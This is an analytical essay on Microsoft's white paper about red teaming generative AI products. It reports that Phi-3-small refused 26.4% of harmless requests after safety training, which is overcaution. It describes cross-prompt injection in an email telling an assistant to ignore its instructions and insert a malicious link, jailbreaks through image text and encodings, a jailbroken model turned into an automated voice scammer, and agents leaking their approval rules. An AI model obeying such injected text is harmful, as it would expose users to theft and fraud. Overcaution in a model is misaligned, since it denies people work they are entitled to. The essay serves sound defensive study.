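# Microsoft's lessons from red teaming 100 generative AI products

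## The white paper and how it describes an attack

AI red teaming is the practice of testing an AI system by acting as an attacker, or as an ordinary user, to find ways it can cause harm. Microsoft has had a dedicated group for this work, the Microsoft AI Red Team (AIRT), since 2018. In January 2025 the company published a white paper, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). The paper sets out the scheme AIRT uses to describe an attack, draws eight lessons from its operations and presents five case studies. All 26 authors worked at Microsoft. The products generate text, images, audio or video, and range from bare models to assistants inside office software.

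The authors wrote partly in answer to doubters. Practitioners had not settled how to run a red-teaming operation, and the introduction acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about whether current efforts work. Their eight lessons, in paraphrase, are these:

1. Find out what the system can do and where people will use it.
2. Breaking an AI system does not require gradients (the internal derivatives of a model, from which some attacks compute their input).
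3. Red teaming is a different activity from safety benchmarking, which scores models on a fixed set of test inputs.
4. Automation helps a team cover more of the possible risks.
5. Human judgment remains crucial.
6. Responsible AI harms, Microsoft's term for harm from what a system says or shows, are common but hard to measure.
7. Large language models (LLMs) make existing security risks worse and bring new ones.
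8. Nobody will ever finish the work of securing AI systems.

Microsoft's launch post condensed the lessons into three takeaways for business leaders: generative AI amplifies old security risks and adds new ones, people are central to securing it, and protection needs several layers of defence. In *On Generative AI Security*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025) wrote that the full list was more useful. He gave no reasons, but the takeaways leave out the parts a tester could act on, which are the advice on where to begin a test and the claim that simple attacks often suffice.

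### The team and its operations

The term "red team" comes from the Cold War. As Ray recounts in *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe* (2024), the US Defense Department ran exercises in which red teams played the Soviets and blue teams played the United States and its allies. Computer security specialists borrowed the name for groups that attack their own side's technology so that its faults can be fixed before a real intruder finds them.

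AIRT began in that tradition. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, one of the paper's authors, founded it in 2018 with cybersecurity experts. Its early targets were ordinary security flaws and classical machine-learning models, which mostly sort or score inputs rather than generate anything. The usual attack on such a model is evasion, in which the attacker alters an input so that the model gets it wrong. In SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team* (2025), Siva Kumar gives the example of researchers who fooled an image recogniser into labelling a panda a gibbon. When the team got early access to OpenAI's language model GPT-4 in 2022, its tools, procedures and catalogue of failures did not work on the new model, and he writes that "in essence, we had to start all over again."

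Bullwinkel and colleagues give two reasons for the change in AIRT's work since then. First, the systems became more capable. Models began to handle images and sound, each of which gives an attacker another way in, and companies began to build agents, which use a language model and tools to act on a user's behalf. An agent with access to files and databases can do damage that a chatbot cannot. Second, Microsoft put generative AI into so many products that testing them all by hand became impractical, so AIRT built PyRIT, an open-source framework that automates part of the testing.

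Researchers elsewhere in Microsoft who had been studying the social harms of generative models joined the security testers. Ray lists a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national security specialist among the later additions.

From 2021 to October 2024, AIRT carried out more than 80 operations on more than 100 products. An operation is one planned exercise and may cover several products. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* (2025), 45% of the products were apps and features, 24% were models, 16% were plugins and 15% were copilots (Microsoft's name for its AI assistants). The white paper distinguishes between a model, which is the trained network alone, and a system, which is the product around it, including its data, tools, filters and servers. Roughly three in four of the products were systems, so AIRT's experience comes mostly from finished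 or nearly finished products.

Microsoft explained in August 2023 why it tests both models and the applications built on them. Red teaming a bare model such as GPT-4 shows early on how people might misuse it, and the developers can use the findings in the next version. For Bing Chat, the GPT-4 search assistant that Microsoft launched in February 2023, the team tested the whole search experience, including safety mechanisms that exist only in the application.

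In 2021, AIRT's operations dealt mainly with application security. Later operations increasingly probed for responsible AI harms, though the team kept testing for security problems such as stolen data and leaked credentials.

Siva Kumar's column and a Microsoft post for business readers both count the 100 products from 2018, but the paper counts them from 2021. The paper's date is better supported, because the paper charts the operations year by year. The operations were probably not spread evenly over that period. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) puts AIRT's operations in 2024 alone at 67. If the team worked at a steady pace that year, and if both documents count operations in the same way, about two thirds of the operations behind the paper took place in its last ten months. AIRT has grown further since then. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*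 (2026) gives more than 100 operations for 2025, which is more than the paper covers in nearly four years.

### The parts of an attack

AIRT tests products as varied as search assistants, image generators and video software, so it needs a uniform way to record what it finds. It uses a threat model ontology, which describes every attack by the same five parts: the system; the actor; the tactics, techniques and procedures; the weakness; and the impact. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain it with a hypothetical attack on an assistant that summarises a user's email.

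The *system* is whatever the team is testing, from a bare model to a complete application. In the example, it is the email assistant, which contains a language model.

The *actor* is the person the red teamers imitate. In this example, the actor is a scammer, who only has to email the assistant's user and needs no access to the assistant itself.

*Tactics, techniques and procedures*, a phrase from computer security, describe what the actor does in increasing detail. A tactic is a stage of the attack, such as reconnaissance. A technique is a method for completing that stage, and a procedure is the list of steps someone else would follow to reproduce the attack. The scammer's technique is cross-prompt injection, also called indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content that the system will read. The email contains hidden text telling the assistant to ignore its previous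 instructions and put a malicious link in its output. Several of the paper's case studies involve another technique called a jailbreak, which is an input that gets a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse. A jailbreaker is typically the person using the model, whereas the user in the email example is the victim and has done nothing unusual.

Where possible, AIRT matches its tactics and techniques to entries in ATT&CK and ATLAS, two public catalogues that the American nonprofit MITRE maintains. ATT&CK covers attacks on computer systems in general and ATLAS covers attacks on AI.

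The *weakness* is the fault that lets the attack work. Language models often fail to separate their instructions from the data they are supposed to process, so the assistant may treat a sentence in an email as a command.

The *impact* is what happens as a result. In the example, it depends on where the link leads. If the user clicks on it, the page might steal data or install malicious software.

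AIRT sorts impacts into security and safety. Security impacts include theft or manipulation of data, the dumping of credentials, and attacks on the model itself, such as making an AI service unavailable. Safety impacts, which AIRT calls responsible AI harms, come from illegal or harmful content, including hate speech, violence, self-harm and child abuse material. The scheme allows for real attacks that combine several techniques, exploit more than one weakness or have more than one impact.

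The ontology also allows for an actor who means no harm. This is probably its largest departure from ordinary security practice, where the red team nearly always plays an enemy. AIRT also plays people who run into a failure by accident, and two of the five case studies have such an actor: a person in distress who talks to a chatbot, and an average user who asks for pictures of office workers. The vocabulary of attack fits these people awkwardly. In the chatbot case, the white paper files the testers' role-play under the tactic "Defense Evasion", although the distressed person they imitate is not evading anything. The ontology can still record such a failure, but "attack" sometimes means only that a system went wrong in normal use.

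AIRT only identifies risks, working independently of the product teams, and leaves repairs to those teams, which have the resources to develop them. Ray describes an intermediate step in which a separate measurement team evaluates how serious a finding is. An advantage of this separation is that the people who look for faults did not build the product. The separation may also help explain why the paper has so little on repairs. Only one of the five case studies, on a security flaw in a video-processing application, describes what the engineers changed.

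### Starting from the impact

Impact comes last in the ontology, but Bullwinkel and colleagues advise red teams to start with it. Their first lesson is to ask what real-world harm the product could do, then work backwards to how an adversary could cause it. A team that starts from its favourite attacks may well get one to work but produce a result that doesn't matter. To decide which harms are realistic, the authors ask what the system can do and where people will use it.

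A system's capabilities determine which attacks are worth trying. Some attackers disguise a forbidden request by encoding it, for instance in base64, which writes data as a string of ordinary characters, or in ASCII art, which makes pictures out of typed symbols. A large model can often decode such text and may then act on it, but a small model may not be able to decode it. The white paper calls the small model "capability constrained" and says that testing it with advanced encodings would probably waste effort. Likewise, it says a small model that knows only the basics of cybersecurity, or of chemical and biological weapons, may not need to be assessed for those risks.

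AIRT's tests of Phi-3, a series of language models from Microsoft, produced a less obvious example. The larger models in the series were generally better at following instructions, which is much of what makes a model useful. The white paper suggests that this may also make them easier to jailbreak, since a jailbreak is itself a set of carefully written instructions. Siva Kumar goes further in his column, writing that in AIRT's experience larger models are easier to jailbreak and smaller ones are "surprisingly more immune". The white paper's explanation is plausible, but neither text gives jailbreak rates by model size, so the claim is best treated as a practitioner's impression. A small model's resistance is also poor protection, because a developer may remove it by making the model better at following instructions.

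Where people use a system determines how much a failure matters. The paper gives the example of a language model that could be used either as a creative writing assistant or to summarise patient records. Microsoft's post for business readers says that language models are prone to "hallucinations", statements with no basis in their source material. An invented detail does little damage in a short story, but in a patient's record it could mislead a doctor. Testing the model alone would therefore not reveal how serious the risk is. It also follows that a product can do harm without containing an advanced model.

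This approach depends on someone foreseeing the harm. The authors concede that real-world impacts are often hard to anticipate, and a team that works backwards from a list of impacts will search hardest for the problems it already expects.

### An experience report

Microsoft employees drew these lessons from tests of their own company's products, and they do not explain how they chose the five cases. They do not count the findings from the 80-odd operations, grade them by severity, or give attack success rates (the share of attempts in which an attack reached its goal). In the study of office pictures, the testers generated 50 images for each prompt and labelled the gender of the people by hand, but the paper shows only four of the images and leaves out the tally.

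Success rates matter more for generative models than for conventional software, because a generative model can respond differently to the same input. In CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026), Dane Sherrets of the security company HackerOne points out that one attack might work once in a hundred attempts and another ninety times. A report that records only that each attack succeeded omits this difference.

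How much this weakens the paper depends on the claim. One successful attack is enough to show that a product was vulnerable, and the case studies are good evidence of that. But several of the lessons are about frequency, such as that basic techniques "often" work as well as sophisticated ones, or that responsible AI harms are "pervasive". Readers would need the total number of cases to judge those claims, and they have only the authors' word. AIRT has tested enough products for its judgment to carry some weight, but nobody outside Microsoft can check it against the record.

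The authors wrote an earlier version of *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* for a workshop at NeurIPS 2024, a large machine-learning conference. That version's abstract explicitly described the insights as "qualitative", a word missing from the abstract of January 2025. The authors also softened the eighth lesson, which originally said that AI safety and security will never be "solved".

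The white paper ends with open questions, including how to standardise red teaming so that organisations can communicate their methods and findings clearly. Bullwinkel and colleagues offer the ontology as a step in that direction. They add that individual frameworks are often too restrictive, and they invite other teams to use whichever parts are helpful. They could have used the ontology to tabulate all of AIRT's operations by actor, technique, weakness and impact, leaving out product names if necessary, but they apply it only to five cases and one imagined email.

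## Testing whole systems and the case for simple attacks

The second lesson in the white paper makes two independent claims. One is that simple attacks often work as well as attacks computed from the model's gradients, and sometimes better. The other is that a team attacking a whole product will find faults that a team attacking only the model will miss.

The two claims are easy to confuse because some of AIRT's operations illustrate both. In one operation, testers used prompts in a language that is scarce in training data to discover a product's internal functions. They then used cross-prompt injection to obtain a script that ran those functions, and used the script to extract private user data. The testers wrote the prompts by hand, and the attack depended on the software around the model. But an attacker can also try a simple trick on a model alone, or a computationally intensive attack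 on a whole product, so each claim needs its own evidence.

### Attacks with and without gradients

A gradient-based attack optimises a model's input. The gradient measures how the model's output would shift if each part of the input changed slightly, so the attacker changes the input in the most promising direction, recomputes the gradient and repeats. Text cannot change by tiny amounts as pixels can, so GCG, a well-known method for language models, uses the gradient to shortlist substitutions, tries many of them and keeps the best. The result is typically a near-gibberish string that the attacker adds to a request.

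Bullwinkel and colleagues call such attacks powerful but often impractical, because they take a lot of computation and usually require full access to the model, which most commercial products do not give. Neither obstacle is absolute. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) notes that an attacker without full access to the target can sometimes compute an input on a substitute model and use it against the target. The paper also quotes Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who wrote that the expensive part is building a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious signature, not the optimisation.

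An attacker can also automate the search without using gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who makes random changes and keeps whichever works best. Language models that developers train to write attacks don't need gradients either, but neither method is simple. So even if attackers can succeed without gradients, a person with a few tricks may not be enough.

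The lesson's slogan comes from the title of a paper by Apruzzese and colleagues, who work at universities and at companies including Meta and Norton. Their cases concern machine learning that detects threats such as spam and phishing, not chatbots. In one case, they looked at web pages that had confused a security company's phishing detector and examined by hand 100 that might have been deliberate attempts to evade it. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the attackers had cropped or masked images, stretched logos and used other tricks that required knowledge of phishing rather than of machine learning. Apruzzese and colleagues published screenshots of all 100 pages.

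This is good evidence about what attackers do but weaker evidence about what works best, because attackers who cannot see inside a detector can't choose gradient-based attacks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) similarly notes that real attackers lack access to the gradients of systems that detect network intrusions, and it cites earlier work that found no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to get past such a system.

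AIRT's own example is a vision language model, which takes an image and a text prompt and answers in text. When the testers typed a request for help with something illegal, the model usually refused. When they placed malicious instructions as text on an image, it often complied. They needed only ordinary access through the model's programming interface, and they attributed the weakness to insufficient safety training. A simple attack was enough to break this model, but Bullwinkel and colleagues report no gradient-based attack on it, so the example can't show that the simple attack was as good as a gradient-based one. Because the testers attacked a model on its own, the example also doesn't support the case for testing whole systems.

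"Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products" also notes that handwritten jailbreaks circulate on online forums much more widely than computed ones. That may be as much because they are easy to write and share as because they work well.

A fair comparison would give both methods the same model, forbidden requests, hours and computing time, but the white paper doesn't include one. AIRT's working conditions may also have skewed its experience. The team ran more than one operation a week in 2024, and a team with little time or access will mostly find attacks that take little effort, even if a longer search might have found others. Trying simple attacks first is still good advice, because a product that fails against one needs repair anyway, but a product that withstands them may still be vulnerable to attacks that take more effort.

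### Faults outside the model

The case for testing whole systems is stronger. Two applications built on the same model can have different weaknesses because they connect it to different data, tools and filters. An attack that works on the model alone may fail against the finished product, and testing only the model won't reveal a fault in a database or server.

AIRT found such a fault in a generative AI application that processed video using an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used open-source program for handling audio and video. The old version allowed server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to make requests on the attacker's behalf. An attacker could potentially reach internal resources and gain higher privileges by uploading a specially made video file. The engineers updated FFmpeg and moved it into an isolated environment without network access. The isolation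 probably matters more in the long run, since it should also limit the damage from flaws found in FFmpeg later.

This attack did not exploit the AI model. A conventional security test of the same service might well have caught it, so the case is mainly a reason for AI red teams to keep doing conventional security work.

*What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) reports a subtler leak in how assistants send their answers. A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words), and many assistants sent each token to the user as soon as the model produced it. Encryption hid the content of the packets but not their size, so an eavesdropper on the network could work out the length of each token.

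Many sentences can fit the same sequence of lengths. A short sentence missing one four-letter noun and one five-letter noun can be completed in nearly 800,000 ways. The researchers therefore trained language models to reconstruct sentences from sequences of lengths. The models used each reconstructed sentence as context for the next and learned the target assistant's style from sample answers. The method accurately reconstructed 29% of the responses and inferred the topic of 55%.

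Bullwinkel and colleagues mention the accurate reconstructions without these percentages and conclude that only more secure transmission could fix the problem. Weiss and colleagues proposed padding the packets at random, grouping tokens, or sending whole answers at once. These measures use more bandwidth or make the assistant feel slower, and they may not be enough. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025), both at Microsoft, used the size and timing of packets to detect whether a user was asking about one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering. For 17 of the 28 models they tested, they projected that an eavesdropper could pick out 5–20% of the money-laundering conversations with no false alarms, even if other conversations were 10,000 times as common. Each of the three defences they tried reduced the leak without eliminating it.

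The work of Weiss and colleagues supports testing whole systems but counts against the preference for simple attacks. Their attack exploits no flaw in the target's model, although the model's predictable style helps the eavesdropper. But the researchers had to train their own language models, which requires computing gradients, though they didn't need access to the inside of the target to do so.

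### Untrusted input

Cross-prompt injection, the hidden-instruction attack in the earlier email example, exploits the model's failure to separate instructions from data. It also depends on the system, which fetches outside documents and gives the model private data or tools that an attacker wants. AIRT has used the method in various operations to change a model's behaviour and extract private data. Developers can defend against it at both levels, by cleaning the product's inputs before the model reads them and by training the model to give some sources of instructions priority over others.

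Bullwinkel and colleagues argue in Lesson 7 that defenses against prompt injection reduce the risk but cannot remove it. They advise designers to assume that a model given untrusted input can produce any output, and that it will reveal any private information in its input. This is a planning assumption, not a forecast that every injection will succeed. It leads engineers to focus more on limiting the harm an email assistant's worst output could do than on guessing whether a hidden command will work. For instance, a successful injection does less harm if the assistant cannot send anything without a separate check.

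### The cost of an attack

The eighth lesson, that nobody will ever finish securing AI systems, is based largely on economics. Bullwinkel and colleagues take the maxim that no system is foolproof from Apruzzese and colleagues, who trace it to a con artist. The defender's practical aim is therefore to make an attack cost more than the attacker gains from it.

If each try costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, an attacker who keeps trying can expect to spend *c*/*p* to succeed. As an invented example, suppose a success is worth $1,000. A handwritten attack that costs $2 per try and works once in 50 tries has an expected cost of $100. A computed attack that costs $300 per try and works half the time has an expected cost of $600. Both would be profitable, but the handwritten attack would earn more, so the attacker has no reason to use the computed one.

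Suppose the developer then retrains the model, and the handwritten attack works only once in 1,000 tries. Its expected cost rises to $2,000, so it is no longer profitable. If the retraining doesn't affect the computed attack, that attack still costs $600, and the attacker switches to it.

The white paper uses this kind of reasoning to explain that real attackers seldom use expensive methods because jailbreaking most models is currently cheap. It also suggests that the preference for simple attacks may not last, since expensive attacks become better value as defenders block the cheap ones. Automation has the opposite effect. An attacker who automates handwritten attempts, cutting the cost of each from $2 to 10 cents, can again expect to spend $100. The calculation leaves out the risk of getting caught and the chance to reuse one successful attack on many victims.

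### A theorem about prompts

Bullwinkel and colleagues think a developer can't reduce an attacker's chance of success to zero. One of their reasons is a theorem by Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. In their summary, if a language model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it, but the theorem itself is narrower than that.

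Wolf and colleagues pick a behaviour, such as politeness, and score every sentence for it from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). They then treat the model's distribution over text, P, as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad part, P₋, before anyone enters a prompt. The theorem assumes that:

- α is greater than zero;
- the bad part stays bad whatever the prompt, with an average score no higher than some negative number γ;
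- the two parts remain distinguishable. On text sampled from the bad part, their predictions for the next sentence differ on average by more than a fixed amount β, however long the text grows. (The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing probability distributions.)

Under these assumptions, for any ε greater than zero there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below γ + ε. The number of sentences that suffices is

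(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4).

In the proof, each sentence typical of the bad part multiplies that part's weight, relative to the good part's, by roughly e^β, so the length of the prompt grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. Making the bad part a thousand times rarer adds about 7/β sentences. The researchers' estimates of β for Llama models run from 5 to 20, so that is at most a sentence or two. In an experiment on Llama 2 13B chat, roughly three sentences were enough to make the model behave badly. Nobody can extract the real bad part from a model, so the researchers sampled their prompts from a copy of the model that they had trained to behave badly.

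The white paper's short version of the result omits its assumptions and states a stronger conclusion. A language model typically gives at least a tiny probability to every string, so the short version would mean that, for any text, some prompt can elicit it. Wolf and colleagues' result concerns the average score of the next sentence, and if γ is only slightly negative, it guarantees only mild misbehaviour. Their abstract comes close to the short version, but it includes the words "within the limits of this framework".

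The theorem is also mainly about a model and its prompt, while a product can filter what goes in and out. Wolf and colleagues themselves suggest that limiting prompt length could in theory serve as a guardrail. The theorem therefore does not prove that every system built on a language model can be broken, though the rule about untrusted input still works as a precaution without it.

### Repair and regulation

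Because a system's safety cannot be guaranteed, Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend break-fix cycles, repeated rounds of red teaming and repair that continue until the system withstands a wide range of attacks. Their example is the Phi-3 series. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues, 2024) describes a five-stage loop. The developers assembled safety data, trained the model on it, measured the result on benchmarks and passed promising versions to AIRT. They then used the weaknesses exposed by AIRT and the benchmarks to guide the next round of data and training.

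AIRT played two kinds of attacker, one who simply asked for harmful content and one who used common encodings, public jailbreaks and gradually escalating conversations. After several rounds, the models produced on average 75% less harmful content in response to a set of AIRT's prompts. AIRT's findings had also shaped the training data, so this figure may overstate how well the models resist unfamiliar attacks. A later model, Phi-3.5-MoE, resisted common jailbreaks in four languages but was still vulnerable to role-play over several turns.

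The repairs may have made Phi-3-small refuse more harmless requests. On one set of test prompts, it refused 96.5% of the harmful requests but also 26.4% of the harmless ones, whereas the older Phi-2 refused hardly any of either. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn more generally that a repair can bring new risks, and they suggest that continual attack and defence may work better than a single round.

The Phi-3 testing has a gap that bears on Lesson 2. Microsoft publishes the weights of these models, so anyone can compute their gradients, yet neither of AIRT's two attackers used them. Haider and colleagues explain that AIRT chose the attackers to match the most common ways users might elicit harmful content. That is reasonable for ordinary misuse, but it doesn't show how the models would fare against someone with more skill and patience.

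According to the white paper, regulation can also make attacks harder by requiring companies to follow strict security practices, and riskier by punishing attackers. Bullwinkel and colleagues offer no evidence on how large either effect is. They use regulation mainly to argue against treating safety as a purely technical problem, and add that even a system guaranteed to obey a set of rules would need more work when the rules changed.

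Microsoft's red team hopes that prompt injection will become like the buffer overflow, a memory error that was a widespread problem in the early 2000s and that layers of defence have since largely contained. The comparison may be too hopeful. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, point out that small code changes often fix conventional flaws, while many well-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. They compare these weaknesses to Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors that the industry manages with partial patches and extra safeguards because it cannot remove them.

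### Two critics and a year of testing agents

Sinha and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, want AI red teaming to become a branch of cyber red teaming. They cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported scanning a system or analysing it for conventional vulnerabilities. Real attackers ignore this division and target whichever part of a system is weakest. Sinha and colleagues therefore ask AI red teams to write an explicit threat model, including the attacker's goals, resources and methods, and to follow it.

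AIRT already does part of this. Its ontology records an actor and their techniques, and the FFmpeg operation began with a scan. But the ontology doesn't include the attacker's budget or expected gain, and Lesson 8 depends on both.

Sinha and colleagues report that opponents of a merger think AI differs in kind from other software and that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a rapidly changing field. The authors reply that attackers use the easiest route, whether or not it involves AI. This argument is convincing for security, but less so for harms that involve no attacker, such as bad advice to someone in distress. For those harms, the authors recommend bringing in psychologists and sociologists.

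In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that the usual idea of a system is too narrow. They want red teams to examine people and institutions as well as software, at every stage from the first proposal to the product's retirement. At the outset, for example, a red team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all. AIRT mostly tests things that already exist, which is too late for that question. Majumdar and colleagues don't show that their framework finds faults other methods miss, and they admit that it would be hard to coordinate. Still, they identify a real limit of AIRT's approach, since no attack on a finished product can show that the company should not have built it.

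More recent evidence comes from agents. In April 2025, AIRT published a taxonomy of the ways agents fail, based largely on interviews and forecasts of likely threats. It added seven categories in June 2026, after a year of testing deployed agents. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* reports that injection through outside content remained the most reliable entry point for attacks. If the agent keeps a memory, one successful injection can carry over into later sessions. Safeguards that relied on human approval failed more consistently than anything else.

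Many of the most damaging attacks also depended on learning how the agent worked internally, and often the testers only had to ask it. Such a disclosure from a chatbot is mostly an embarrassment, but an agent that describes its tools and approval rules shows an attacker how the system is built.

These findings support both halves of Lesson 2. Asking a question is a very simple attack, and Microsoft notes that several of the new failures appeared only over complete tasks, so tests of the model alone would not have revealed them. However, the evidence again comes from the same team, gives frequencies such as "high" instead of counts, and includes no comparison with computed attacks. Microsoft also writes that the year's work falsified some of the 2025 predictions, but its summary does not identify them.

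## How red teaming differs from safety benchmarking

A safety benchmark mainly counts failures. It gives every model the same questions and marks the answers the same way, so a difference in score should reflect a difference between the models. A red team usually keeps the system fixed and varies the inputs, and it may revise what counts as a failure as it works. This lets it find harms nobody has listed, but makes its results hard to compare. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the outcome can depend on who is on the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds they run and which tools the model can use.

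At Microsoft, partner teams run benchmarks such as ToxiGen, a hate speech dataset, while the AI Red Team (AIRT) tailors its tests to particular products and looks for new kinds of harm.

### The case against relying on benchmarks

In Lesson 3, Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that a dataset can only measure harms that someone has already thought of, but a model with new abilities may cause others. Their example is that the latest language models may be more persuasive than older chatbots, which led AIRT to ask how criminals might use them. It is almost true by definition that a dataset misses harms nobody has thought of, but the gap is temporary. Once a red team has described a harm, someone can write a dataset for it, as the white paper recommends. Benchmarks therefore lag behind new harms, and the lag matters most when models are changing quickly.

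Their other argument, which follows from Lesson 1, is that no single set of benchmarks can establish that a system is safe if harm depends on where people use it. They draw on *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021), which criticises two famous tests of ability: ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, and GLUE, a set of English-language tasks. Researchers often treated high scores on these as progress towards general visual or language understanding. But GLUE's creators picked its tasks from 30 proposals by colleagues, and about 45% of ImageNet's pictures came from the United States, against 1% from China. The paper also repeats the researcher Kiri Wagstaff's point that 80% accuracy might be good enough for classifying irises but not for deciding which wild mushrooms to eat.

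The mushroom example applies easily to safety, but Raji and colleagues criticise general-purpose benchmarks much more than fixed tests in general. They want benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks, and audits and adversarial testing for broader questions. A hospital could follow their advice by building a fixed test for its own record summariser.

The white paper cites *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) more loosely, for the claim that benchmarks often fail to fully capture the capabilities associated with them. *Safetywashing* reports something closer to the opposite: many safety benchmarks capture general capability too well. Ren and colleagues combined 12 ordinary benchmarks into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then checked whether the models ranked in the same order on safety tests. Around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. For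 ETHICS, which tests knowledge of everyday morality, the correlation was 82%. A developer could raise such a score just by training a more capable model and then present the result as progress on safety, which is what the title means.

The pattern did not hold for every benchmark. Three common tests of bias had correlations with capability below 40%, which Ren and colleagues count as low. Resistance to three sets of jailbreaks tended to fall somewhat as capability rose, with correlations between −28% and −43%. This is weak outside support for AIRT's impression that larger models are easier to jailbreak. Ren and colleagues conclude that researchers should design benchmarks that don't track capability. They did not test whether red teaming does any better.

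### An automated scammer

Case study 2 is AIRT's example of a harm outside the usual datasets. The testers jailbroke a state-of-the-art language model into accepting the role of a scammer and gave it information about persuasion techniques. They then connected it to one tool that turned a person's speech into text and another that read the model's answers aloud in a realistic voice. The resulting scammer could hold a spoken conversation without a human operator.

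This was a proof of concept, and the white paper does not report testing it on potential victims. The paper lists a user falling for the scam under "Impact", but the testers foresaw this harm and did not observe it.

The case supports Lesson 3 as far as discovery goes. Testing the model with a dataset of written requests could show whether it agrees to write a scam, but probably not that someone could build a talking scammer from readily available parts. The automation is new, although fraud is an old harm.

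According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), red-teaming exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, and reports rarely compare the result with what motivated people could do using conventional tools such as web search. The exercises therefore rarely show how much the model would help a real criminal. To find out in the scammer's case, a study would compare how many people fraudsters deceive with and without the model, and at what cost. It would need a set procedure and a scoring rule, so following up the red team's discovery would require something much more like a benchmark.

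### Fifty pictures per prompt

In case study 4, AIRT tested an image generator for gender bias. The prompts described people in everyday scenes without stating anyone's gender. One described a secretary standing and talking to a seated boss in a conference room. The test used 50 hand-labelled images per prompt.

AIRT's test of how an image generator depicts secretaries and bosses was nearly a small benchmark. Raji and colleagues define a benchmark as a dataset and a metric that a community adopts for comparing methods. AIRT had fixed prompts and a way of labelling the results, and the obvious metric is the share of secretaries or bosses shown as women, but it had no comparison. If another team ran the same prompts on a second generator and labelled the pictures the same way, the exercise would become a benchmark with no change to the test. The distinction in Lesson 3 is therefore better understood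 as one between purposes than between kinds of test. AIRT was red teaming when it decided to look at office scenes and to imitate a user with no bad intentions, and it was measuring when it ran the prompts and labelled the pictures.

Fifty pictures are enough to reveal a strong stereotype but not to rank similar models. If 40 of the 50 secretaries were women, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of women would run from about 67% to 89%, so a generator that produced 35 women might have the same true share. More pictures would narrow the interval but would not show what the share ought to be. Some people would want equal numbers of men and women, while others would want the proportions found in real offices.

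### Why responsible AI harms are hard to measure

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe three difficulties behind Lesson 6. When a prompt produces a harmful response, testers may not know how likely it is to happen again. They also have little insight into why it happened, so they have little idea which other prompts would have the same effect. Finally, people may disagree about whether the response is harmful at all, so evaluators need a detailed policy covering many scenarios. Traditional security flaws, by contrast, are usually reproducible and explainable, and their severity is easier to judge.

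Two of these difficulties come from the model and have little to do with the type of harm. A malicious instruction hidden in an email can lead to data theft, which is plainly a security failure, but it too may work only some of the time, for reasons nobody can fully explain. Of these difficulties, only the disagreement about what counts as harm separates responsible AI from security.

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. They call a risk "dissentive" if people disagree about its definition or seriousness, as with hate speech, and "consentive" if everyone agrees the output is unacceptable, as with leaked private information. Of the 104 research papers they classified, 69 dealt only with dissentive risks and 19 only with consentive ones. They think this balance is wrong, partly because efforts to suppress disputed content have made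 models refuse harmless requests.

Lesson 6 also compares the ordinary users and attackers that AIRT imitates. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it "probably worse" for an ordinary user to get harmful content than for an attacker to get the same content, but they don't explain why. One likely reason is that the ordinary user, unlike the attacker, did not seek the content and isn't prepared for it. Another is scale. If a model answers an ordinary question badly once in 10,000 times and people ask it a million times a day, there are about 100 failures a day without any attacker. The judgment seems right for a demeaning stereotype or bad advice to someone in distress. It is less convincing for weapon instructions, where the main danger comes from a reader who intends to use them.

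### What repeated runs can show

Of the three difficulties, repetition helps most with the unknown likelihood. If a prompt causes a failure with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a failure has a 2% chance of occurring on each run, testers who do 50 runs have about a 36% chance of never seeing it.

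A system can pass every run of a test and still have a fairly high failure rate. After 50 runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate *p* is about 5.8%, found by solving (1 − *p*)⁵⁰ = 0.05. (For *n* runs, the limit is roughly 3/*n*, which here gives 6%.) Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 runs without a failure. If all the runs used one prompt, the limit applies only to that prompt, with the same model and settings. A slightly different wording may have a very different failure rate.

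The problem gets worse as harms get rarer. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) considers a model that passes a benchmark of 520 prompts without a failure and might have a failure rate of either one in 1,000 prompts or one in 2,000. The clean result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, so someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would still give the higher one a probability of about 43%.

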